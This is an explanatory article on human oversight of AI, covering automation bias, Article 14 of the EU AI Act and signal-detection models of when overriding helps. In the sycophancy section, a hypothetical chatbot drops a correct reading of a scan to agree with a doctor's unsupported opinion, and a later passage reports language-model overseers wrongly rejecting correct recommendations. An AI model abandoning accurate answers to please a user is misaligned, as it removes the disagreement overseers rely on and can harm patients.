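# Human oversight of AI and the ability to notice when to override it: the effects of automation bias and sycophancy

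## What it means to oversee and override an AI system

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may cause. Overseers usually intervene by overriding the system, which means rejecting, changing or stopping something it has produced and substituting a human decision. Lawmakers rely on human oversight, most prominently in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. How well oversight works depends partly on automation bias and sycophancy. Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow automated output instead of looking for evidence themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy.

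Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 head scans through an AI system that labels each one "bleed" or "no bleed". A doctor then reviews the scans with their labels and may change any label. Suppose also that 100 of the patients have a bleed. The system catches 80 of these bleeds, misses 20, and wrongly labels another 30 scans "bleed". That makes 950 right labels and 50 wrong ones, and nothing on the screen shows the doctor which are wrong.

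The phrase "a doctor checks the AI" combines four different things. First, the doctor is present, sitting at the screen as every scan passes in front of her. Second, she has permission to override the AI, through a button in the software and the hospital's rules. Third, she has to notice when a label is wrong, such as the one on scan 412. This is error detection, which means telling wrong outputs from right ones while something can still be done. Fourth, she has to act, which may require extra time, a written justification or an argument with a colleague. A hospital can create presence and permission by issuing a policy, but it cannot make her notice errors that way, and if she notices nothing, she has no reason to override the AI. She may also notice a possible error and still not act, as when she sees a faint shadow, doubts herself and lets the label stand.

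Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include a similar distinction in their definition of oversight. They write that to intervene, an overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also point out that people other than the one at the screen can oversee the system. A senior radiologist may audit past decisions, and engineers may watch for a slow decline in the system's accuracy. These checks can catch errors the doctor misses, but often too late to help the patient on scan 412.

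Counting overrides is a poor way to measure how good the doctor is at this. Suppose she changes 49 labels, 30 of them wrong and 19 of them right. Her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Her rate of mistaken overrides, the share of right outputs that she overrides, is 19 out of 950, or 2%. The hospital ends up with 39 wrong labels, 20 that she let through and 19 that she introduced, which is only somewhat better than the 50 it started with. If her hit rate stayed the same but her rate of mistaken overrides were 4%, the hospital would end up with 58 wrong labels, more than if she had changed nothing. Because right labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, a small increase in the rate of mistaken overrides adds many wrong labels.

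She over-relied on the AI when she accepted 20 wrong labels and under-relied on it when she rejected 19 right ones. Telling her to be more suspicious would probably reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, which is why researchers distinguish between an overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and her general reluctance to object (the criterion).

### Automation bias and complacency

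The term automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used it for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People making these errors rely on the machine's output instead of looking carefully for themselves.

The errors take two forms. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor's 890 scans labeled "no bleed" contain 20 bleeds, and she will miss most of them if she moves through those scans quickly. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence against it. The doctor can make this error by confirming any of the 30 false "bleed" labels although the image looks normal.

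A commission error can therefore happen in different ways. One doctor never studies the image. Another studies it, sees nothing wrong, and decides that the system must have detected something she can't see. The hospital could help the first doctor by requiring her to study the image, but that wouldn't help the second, who already has.

Complacency overlaps with automation bias. Human-factors researchers use the word for poor monitoring of a system that people take to be reliable, and they measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people catch with and without automation. Complacency concerns attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns decisions about particular cases. Omission errors are often the visible result of complacency, and some researchers have proposed treating complacency and automation bias as one phenomenon. Commission errors are the reason to keep them separate,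 since a doctor can be fully attentive and still defer to a wrong label.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is much older than present-day AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the human operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hard part of the job, and the operator is now out of practice. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by acting on it and seeing what happens. Manual operators used to come into the control room at least 15 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and automatic control may have hidden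 the growing fault by compensating for it until it was out of control.

Bainbridge also argued, based on vigilance experiments from around 1950, that even a highly motivated person monitoring a source where very little happens can keep effective visual attention on it for at most about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

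Bainbridge's most troubling point is that when a plant uses a computer for a decision because human judgment is not good enough, even an attentive human monitor has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting what the computer decides. She called this "an impossible task".

The argument fits some settings better than others. The doctor in the example has the image in front of her, can stop to think, and can often judge a scan without help. But she may lose that ability over time if she only ever reads scans with labels on them. Bainbridge suspected that the people monitoring automated systems in her day, most of them former manual operators, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. She did not expect better machines to solve this problem. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because operators rarely have to step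 in.

### The experiments of Skitka and Mosier

In the 1990s two psychologists, Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to measure these errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to stay lined up with a moving target. At the same time, the student had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and respond whenever a gauge went into the red. The student had ten seconds to respond before the gauge returned to normal. The session consisted of eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, with 100 events in total.

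Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 of the events correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong directive for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
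| Events missed, out of the six with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The events were therefore not simply hard to see. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, even though the same screen showed accurate gauges. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

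The aid was still worth having, since it gained its users about eleven correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost them about six on the rest. But students using the aid were right on 88.67 events out of 100, and the aid alone would have been right on 88. On average, the students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, then lost about five of the events it had got right, some perhaps because they were slow rather than because they disagreed with it. Their supervision therefore added less than one correct response per 100 events, even though they had a perfect source of evidence in plain view and full power to ignore the aid.

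The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors very well. Asked afterwards, they guessed that it had been about 81% reliable for announcements and 82% for directives, when the true figure was 94% for both. Errors of both kinds were associated with a feeling that the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the task.

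Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Neither kind of error changed when students worked in pairs, when each directive included the word "Verify", or when training told students they must verify. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to question a message on the screen than to remember to check when no message appears.

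Professional pilots did no better than the undergraduates, though they had better reasons to care than students earning course credit, who may not have cared much whether their simulated aircraft stayed on course. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

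These trials had no group of pilots flying without the alerting system, so they cannot show how many would have shut the engine down anyway. In a study by other researchers, which Aviation Today also reports, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the problem automatically.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) looks back on the studies of pilots and reports that some justified the shutdown by recalling several other indicators that had confirmed the fire, though the simulator had shown none. As far as these pilots could remember, the evidence had agreed with the machine, so they were not knowingly following it against the evidence. This should worry anyone who audits oversight by asking the overseers. Mosier also reports that pilots with a stronger personal sense of accountability checked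 the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether an employer could produce the same effect by holding people to account.

### Sycophancy, and the disappearance of disagreement

In all of these experiments, the automated advice stayed the same whatever the person thought, just as the fire message did not depend on the pilot's opinion of the engine. But the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, depend on everything the user has typed, including opinions.

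Suppose the hospital gives its doctor a chatbot that can read images, and she asks it about scan 412. It answers that the bright patch is probably fresh blood. She writes back, "It looks like an old calcification to me." The chatbot then agrees that the patch fits a calcification better and says that nothing urgent seems necessary. The only new information between the two answers is the doctor's opinion, for which she gave no reason.

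A chatbot is being sycophantic when its answer shifts towards the user's opinion without evidence to justify the shift. If the doctor had mentioned a scan from a year earlier with the same patch in the same place, the chatbot would have been right to change its answer, since fresh blood does not sit unchanged for a year. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy* that it has no consistent definition, and that researchers apply it to agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much, and holding back corrective feedback. False agreement and withheld correction matter most for oversight, because each removes a warning that the overseer could have used. One suspected cause of sycophancy is training that rewards models for answers people like.

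Sycophancy doesn't fit well with the picture of a doctor correcting labels. On scan 412, the chatbot's first answer was right and the doctor was about to wrongly override it. She might have stopped if the chatbot had kept to its answer. If she had mentioned the calcification in her opening question, the chatbot might have agreed with her from the start. Its output would then have contained the same error as her own opinion, so she would have found nothing to correct, however carefully she compared the two.

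Automation bias makes a person more likely to accept an AI system's output, and sycophancy makes the system more likely to agree with the person. Both make disagreement less likely, and disagreement is usually what prompts a doctor to recheck a scan. She can still override the system, and the hospital can truthfully say so, but that power may not protect the patient if the doctor cannot tell which outputs are wrong.

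## The argument that overriding requires noticing errors

The doubt about the doctor's power to override comes from a short argument:

1. An override improves the result only when it falls on a wrong output.
2. An overseer who cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones will override both at about the same rate.
3. When most outputs are right, overriding both at the same rate adds more errors than it removes.
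4. The power to override single outputs therefore protects people only if the overseer can tell, at least some of the time, which outputs are wrong.

Suppose the doctor changes 50 of her 1,000 labels at random. On average, she corrects 2.5 of the 50 wrong labels and makes 47.5 of the 950 right ones wrong. The hospital then has 95 wrong labels, compared with 50 if she had changed none.

The argument is weaker where an override does not swap one answer for its opposite. A worker who stops a factory robot unnecessarily loses a few minutes of production, whereas a necessary stop may save a colleague from serious injury. He can therefore reasonably stop the robot on weak evidence, even if most of his stops prove unnecessary. He still needs some evidence, because random stops would prevent an injury only by luck.

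An overseer can also override by rule. If the doctor knows that the system is unreliable on scans of small children, she can ignore its labels on all such scans and rely on her own reading, without suspecting any particular label. But someone must first have discovered this weakness.

### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

Noticing an error is not enough to correct it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

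- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does one whose organisation ignores her objections by default.
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including knowledge that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The overseer can be unsure about a good deal as long as she knows enough to act well.
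- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Someone who has hardly slept may lack it. So may someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** are the wish to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, may meet every condition except this one.

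Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also review sixteen factors that help or hinder her. In their assessment, automation bias can damage every condition except causal power. A hospital that tests only whether the override button works will therefore miss the damage. Accountability can help by making an overseer who has to justify herself pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a doubtful output stand.

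The definition's weak point is the word "sufficient". The doctor who catches 60% of wrong labels has some epistemic access, but it is unclear from the definition whether she has enough. Sterz and colleagues left the word vague on purpose because a hospital and a music service need different levels of protection, and they do not say how effective oversight must be in a given setting. Their conditions can help a hospital work out why oversight failed, but the hospital has to measure how many errors its doctors catch to find out whether it is failing.

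They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A doctor who had no means of recognising the wrong label on scan 412 is therefore not morally to blame for accepting it, even if she signed the report. They acknowledge that legal responsibility may be different.

Gaube and colleagues look more closely at how noticing can fail. The relevant information must first be available. The doctor cannot use an earlier scan showing that the patch on scan 412 is an old calcification if that scan is in another hospital's archive. She must also detect the information, which she may not do if the earlier scan is in the patient's file but several menus away. Then she must interpret it correctly, and she may still draw the wrong conclusion after comparing the two scans. Finally, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, as well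 as a feasible way to do so, and a ten-minute override is hardly feasible when her waiting room is full.

These failures need different remedies. Giving the doctor more information will not help her if she already overlooks what she has. Automation bias mostly affects how well she detects and interprets information. Sycophancy can deprive her of information, because she loses the useful clue that the chatbot's disagreement would have given her, and she may even take its agreement as independent confirmation.

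### Tracking and tracing

A separate line of thought comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners want these weapons kept under "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

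The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it meets the condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photos showed snow. It sorted new photos correctly, but it was not tracking wolves, because it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that tracked the right things would detect children near a target and would hold fire if its commander had reason to spare them.

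The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, then nobody has both kinds of understanding and the condition fails.

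Neither condition requires a person to check every output. Tracking requires someone or something to tell one case from another, but the machine may do it. If a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, a person has to do so for each attack, or commanders have to restrict the weapon to places where no one needs to make that distinction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can exercise control from far away and long in advance, so they disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, who insist that a human operator must approve every attack shortly before it happens. Similarly, a city could keep self-driving cars that cannot deal with cyclists under control by putting cars and cyclists in separate lanes. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition.

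Meaningful control in this sense does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon and therefore to blame. She would fail as an overseer by the standards of Sterz and colleagues because her intentions do not fit the role. Tracking and tracing are mainly meant to keep someone answerable for what a system does. A hospital's scan reader could still miss 20 bleeds even if an engineer there understood it perfectly and accepted responsibility for it.

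### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers do not have to comply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or criminal proceedings, and the later one to systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU product-safety law.

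The article lists five things a system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column shows how Sterz and colleagues match these five to their own conditions.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the doctor | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it misses one bleed in five, and watching for odd results | Epistemic access |
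| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a "no bleed" label may stop her from looking properly | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a probability score next to the label means | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Changing a label, or reading the scan without one | Causal power, self-control |
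| Intervene in the system, or stop it safely | Switching the labels off for the whole department | Causal power, self-control |

The duty to monitor comes closest to a duty to notice errors. But a doctor can understand the system's limits without being able to tell whether it is wrong about a particular scan. If she knows how often it misses bleeds, she can work out that about one "no bleed" label in 45 is wrong, but not which ones. The list also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch, and providers need to follow it only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues add that the list does not mention the system's input, although seeing the input can be just as important. For example, a doctor needs to see the scans to check the labels.

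Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the Act's duty concerning automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty only to tell overseers that the bias exists. They argue that this would not be enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective, and that providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely.

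Skitka's experiments on remedies at least partly support their worry. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced only commission errors, so awareness may help the doctor question a false "bleed" label but do much less for patients whose bleeds the system missed.

The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans the doctor reads in an hour and what training she gets, and it influences how tired she is. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the hospital would share the duty to the extent that it controls the causes.

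Enforcing the duty would be difficult because a single decision rarely shows why the doctor accepted a wrong label. She may have deferred to the machine or misread the scan on her own. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might, for example, check time stamps for signs of inattention. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a technique that could supply better evidence. Software for X-ray security screening can insert fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tell the screeners which ones they missed. A hospital could plant wrong labels in a similar way and count how many its doctors catch.

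Planting errors works only where people agree on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider's fairness threshold is 80%, the result counts as unfair. But an overseer may look at the candidates and judge it fair, and a court applying discrimination law need not accept the provider's threshold. Unless the parties agree on whether the result is fair, nobody can say that automation bias led the overseer to the wrong answer.

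A provider can also avoid Article 14, including its duty concerning automation bias, by assessing its own system as not high-risk. One possible ground is that the provider does not intend the system to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the reviewer may over-rely on the system whatever the provider intended.

### The charge that oversight rules make matters worse

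Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can do harm as well as fail to work. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they rely on an ability to oversee algorithms that, on the evidence, people do not have. In Green's view, such policies give a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and both the agency and its supplier can avoid accountability for the harm that the algorithm does. The EDPS is also concerned that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes.

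The charge is partly empirical and partly political. Experiments can show that people oversee algorithms badly, but a survey of policies cannot show how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without an oversight rule to reassure the public. Some might have used the same algorithms with no human check at all. The charge is strongest where a promise of human review helped win approval for a system the public would otherwise have rejected.

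Green would still let governments use algorithms under human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can carry out the oversight it has planned. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Sterz and colleagues take this criticism seriously but warn against dismissing human oversight before it is clear what effective oversight would involve.

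### Oversight that does not depend on spotting single errors

People who defend oversight can accept that the doctor will miss errors but deny that this matters very much. Most of the safety around machines comes from safeguards that don't depend on someone spotting a fault just before it causes harm. Engineers limit what a machine can do, inspectors test samples, customers complain, and authorities take dangerous products off the market. On this view, what one tired person notices at a screen is a poor measure of oversight because it leaves out these other safeguards.

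Limits set in advance are the strongest example. Engineers can build an automated insulin pump that cannot deliver more than a certain dose per hour. That limit holds even if the software miscalculates and nobody notices. Limits may become more important as AI systems act in long chains of steps. Gaube and colleagues expect that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting AI agents in real time, and may have to build in guardrails before deployment. However, a limit protects only against failures its designers foresaw. For example, a maximum dose does not protect a patient whose pump delivers too little insulin.

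Audits can find failures that nobody foresaw, but they find them late. Suppose a senior radiologist rereads 100 of the 890 scans labeled "no bleed", chosen at random, and recognises every bleed among them. On average she will find about two of the 20 missed bleeds, and roughly one such audit in eleven will find none. This may be enough to show the hospital that its system needs work, but the audit doesn't help the other 18 or so patients whose bleeds were missed. The EDPS makes the same criticism of sampling, and suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

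The radiologist still has to tell a bleed from a calcification, but she can do it without hurry, without seeing the label, and perhaps with a later scan on which the bleed has become obvious. Auditors also have to measure the right thing. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The doctor who catches 60% of wrong labels also leaves 95% of all labels unchanged, and so would a doctor who changed 49 labels at random. An agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether people are catching errors.

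A hospital can also look for problems in aggregate statistics. If its AI system, which flags 110 of every 1,000 scans, suddenly flagged only 60, engineers would have good reason to suspect a fault, even if they could not identify one affected patient. Statistics can also reveal unfairness that is invisible in any single decision, such as a lower selection rate for women. They are less useful for revealing an error that has always been there, because a system that has missed small bleeds since its first day will produce steady figures.

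Appeals bring in people who may know more than the overseer. Someone who has applied for a benefit knows her own income and can spot a mistake that no official would notice. But she must know there is a decision to challenge, and the EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system has made decisions about them. A patient who goes home with an undetected bleed has no reason to complain until she becomes ill. Whoever hears an appeal also has to work out who is right, possibly while looking at the same AI output.

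Colleagues can notice errors too. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, its developers and the people it affects. Banks also worries that professionals will ask each other for advice less often when an AI system gives them answers that look certain. The EDPS recommends having a second person review critical decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently at the same time. Independence matters because two doctors who have both seen the same wrong label may make the same mistake. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared one aid, did no better than students working alone.

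Finally, an authority can prohibit or withdraw a system. The EDPS thinks that emotion recognition in recruitment should be rejected outright. An authority that agreed would need to know only that the software was unfit for the purpose or that using it violated people's rights, not which candidates it had misjudged.

Of these measures, only limits and prohibitions can work without anyone noticing a failure while the system is running, and both usually depend on someone having recognised the danger beforehand. The others shift the task of noticing to an auditor, an engineer, a colleague or the person affected. This is often an improvement, because these people may have more time, better information or a wider view. The original argument therefore holds for overriding single outputs, but it does not show that oversight as a whole must fail when the person at the screen misses an error.

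A later check is more useful when the harm can still be repaired. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can pay back what it owes, though the claimant may have gone hungry in the meantime. A hospital that discovers a missed bleed a month later can only use the discovery to protect future patients.

### The value of a human decision apart from its accuracy

Some arguments for human decisions do not depend on catching errors. Green sets out the case that doing justice to individuals calls for human judgment about their particular circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven review objections to autonomous weapons, including the view that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may also reflect a preference for human decisions. The Act names automation bias but not algorithm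 aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than people. Lawmakers may have been willing to accept some human mistakes to keep machines from making the decisions.

An overseer can serve these values without being better than the machine at finding errors, but she must make the decision herself. A claimant who wants a person to consider her circumstances doesn't get that from an official who accepts a score without opening her file, even if the score is right. Automation bias can therefore defeat this purpose of oversight even when it causes no error.

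Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the score had been decisive for the final decision on a loan. If it had, the law could treat the decision as automated even though a person had the power to decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

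## What a power to override is worth: formal models

Sterz and colleagues left open how much an overseer must be able to notice. For a choice between two answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", we can calculate the point at which her overrides start to do more good than harm.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the AI's error rate, H the overseer's hit rate and F her rate of mistaken overrides. When there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. The overseer therefore corrects a share p × H of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − p) × F. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides help only if

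p × H > (1 − p) × F

Equivalently, H ÷ F must be greater than (1 − p) ÷ p, the number of right outputs for every wrong one.

Suppose a second hospital has an older system that mislabels 100 of every 1,000 scans. The doctor there catches 60% of the wrong labels and mistakenly overrides 10% of the right ones. She corrects 60 labels, misses 40 wrong ones and makes 90 of the 900 right ones wrong, so the hospital ends up with 130 wrong labels instead of 100. Her hit rate is six times her rate of mistaken overrides, but it would have to be more than nine times that rate for her overrides to reduce the number of errors.

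The doctor catches most of the wrong labels but still makes the hospital's results worse. She judges 870 of the 1,000 labels correctly, and she would judge 900 correctly by trusting them all. Gaube and colleagues describe an aim beyond error detection, which they call synergy. Overseers intervene on wrong outputs and trust right ones, so that person and AI together do better than either alone.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

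She could improve by seeing more in the scans or by objecting less readily. Signal detection theory, which researchers have applied in fields such as radar and medical diagnosis, measures the two separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study people who oversee AI. They count unfair outputs as errors too.

In the simplest version of the theory, each scan leaves the doctor with some degree of suspicion about its label, and she overrides the label if her suspicion passes a cut-off. Her suspicion follows one bell curve for right labels and another of the same shape for wrong labels, but the curve for wrong labels is centred higher because they tend to look more suspicious. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion,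 c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the centres, so a higher c means the doctor is more reluctant to override.

Nobody can see these curves, but anyone who knows H and F can work out both numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. For the doctor at the second hospital, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(10%) is −1.282, so her d′ is about 1.54 and her c is about 0.51.

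Her criterion is much too low for this system. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so she should override only when what she sees is at least nine times as likely with a wrong label as with a right one. In the bell-curve model, this puts the criterion at c = ln(9) ÷ d′, or about 1.43. If she moved it there, her hit rate would fall to about 25% and her rate of mistaken overrides to about 1.4%. She would let 75 wrong labels stand and wrongly override between 12 and 13 right ones, leaving the hospital with about 87 wrong labels.

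She reduces her errors from 130 to 87 without learning anything new about scans. But her overrides fall from 150 to about 38, and a manager who saw only that drop might suspect automation bias.

Suppose her d′ were only 0.5. If she still caught 60% of the wrong labels, she would spoil about 40% of the right ones, and the hospital would have about 402 wrong labels. Her best criterion would be about 4.4, at which she would override roughly one label in 300,000, so in practice she should leave the labels alone.

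Reluctance to override can therefore be the right response to a good system, but losing sensitivity is always harmful. With the best possible criterion at each level, the second hospital would have about 50 wrong labels if the doctor's d′ were 2.5, 87 if it were 1.54, 99 if it were 1, and 100 if it were 0.5. Automation bias can lower a doctor's sensitivity, if she stops studying the images, or raise her criterion, if she studies them but still defers to the machine.

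Testing only whether people catch errors is misleading because it rewards suspicion, and a candidate who objects to everything gets full marks. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design tests of how well people work with AI. They recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and counting how many the candidate wrongly changes. They also add 0.5 to the count of hits, and make a similar correction for false alarms, because short tests often produce rates of 0% or 100%, and the z-score of either is infinite.

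Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this sort of suspicion in AI overseers. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The customer review that exposed the fault was always shown. The versions differed only in whether each review was labelled with its restaurant and in how detailed an account of the supposed checks came with the recommendation. The models rejected 99.3% of the faulty recommendations with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two most advanced models barely changed.

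Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of the criterion. That is plausible, but hit rates so close to 100% make d′ hard to measure. The difference between 99.3% and 99.99% is tiny in a sample of this size but large after the z-transformation, so some loss of sensitivity could have gone undetected.

### Why a more accurate AI is harder to oversee

The break-even rule becomes stricter as the AI improves. The table shows what would happen if the doctor with a d′ of 1.54 oversaw four systems, first with her original habits and then with the best criterion for each.

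| AI's error rate | H must be more than this many times F | Wrong labels per 1,000, AI alone | With H at 60% and F at 10% | With the same d′ and the best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 160 | 149 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 130 | 87 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 115 | 47 |
| 2% | 49 | 20 | 106 | just under 20 |

Even her original habits remove 40 errors with the worst system, but they multiply the errors by five with the best one. With the best system, a hit rate of 60% would correct 12 wrong labels, so she would reduce errors only if she changed fewer than 12 of the 980 correct ones. If she sets her criterion perfectly, she prevents about one error in every 3,000 scans. It would be hard to justify her salary on that basis, and hard for her to stay alert.

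This quantifies Bainbridge's complaint about asking people to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do. But the table holds d′ constant, and a better system might make different kinds of errors. If its remaining 20 errors are absurd, such as a "bleed" label on a knee scan, the doctor's sensitivity to them could be very high and her supervision well worth having. If they are the 20 faintest bleeds, her sensitivity will probably be lower than before.

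### Unequal costs

A missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may mean another scan and more worry. When the harms differ, both sides of the break-even rule have to include them. Overriding helps if p × H × (harm from leaving an error) exceeds (1 − p) × F × (harm from a mistaken override). The doctor at the second hospital corrects 60 wrong labels and makes 90 correct ones wrong, so her original habits would be worth keeping if leaving an error were more than one and a half times as bad as introducing one.

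The best criterion for overriding moves too. The formula that Peh and colleagues use gives how many times likelier the overseer's evidence must be with a wrong output than with a right one before she should override. This threshold is the ratio of right to wrong outputs, multiplied by the loss from a mistaken override and divided by the loss from a missed error. In the full version, each loss includes the benefit that the correct decision would have brought.

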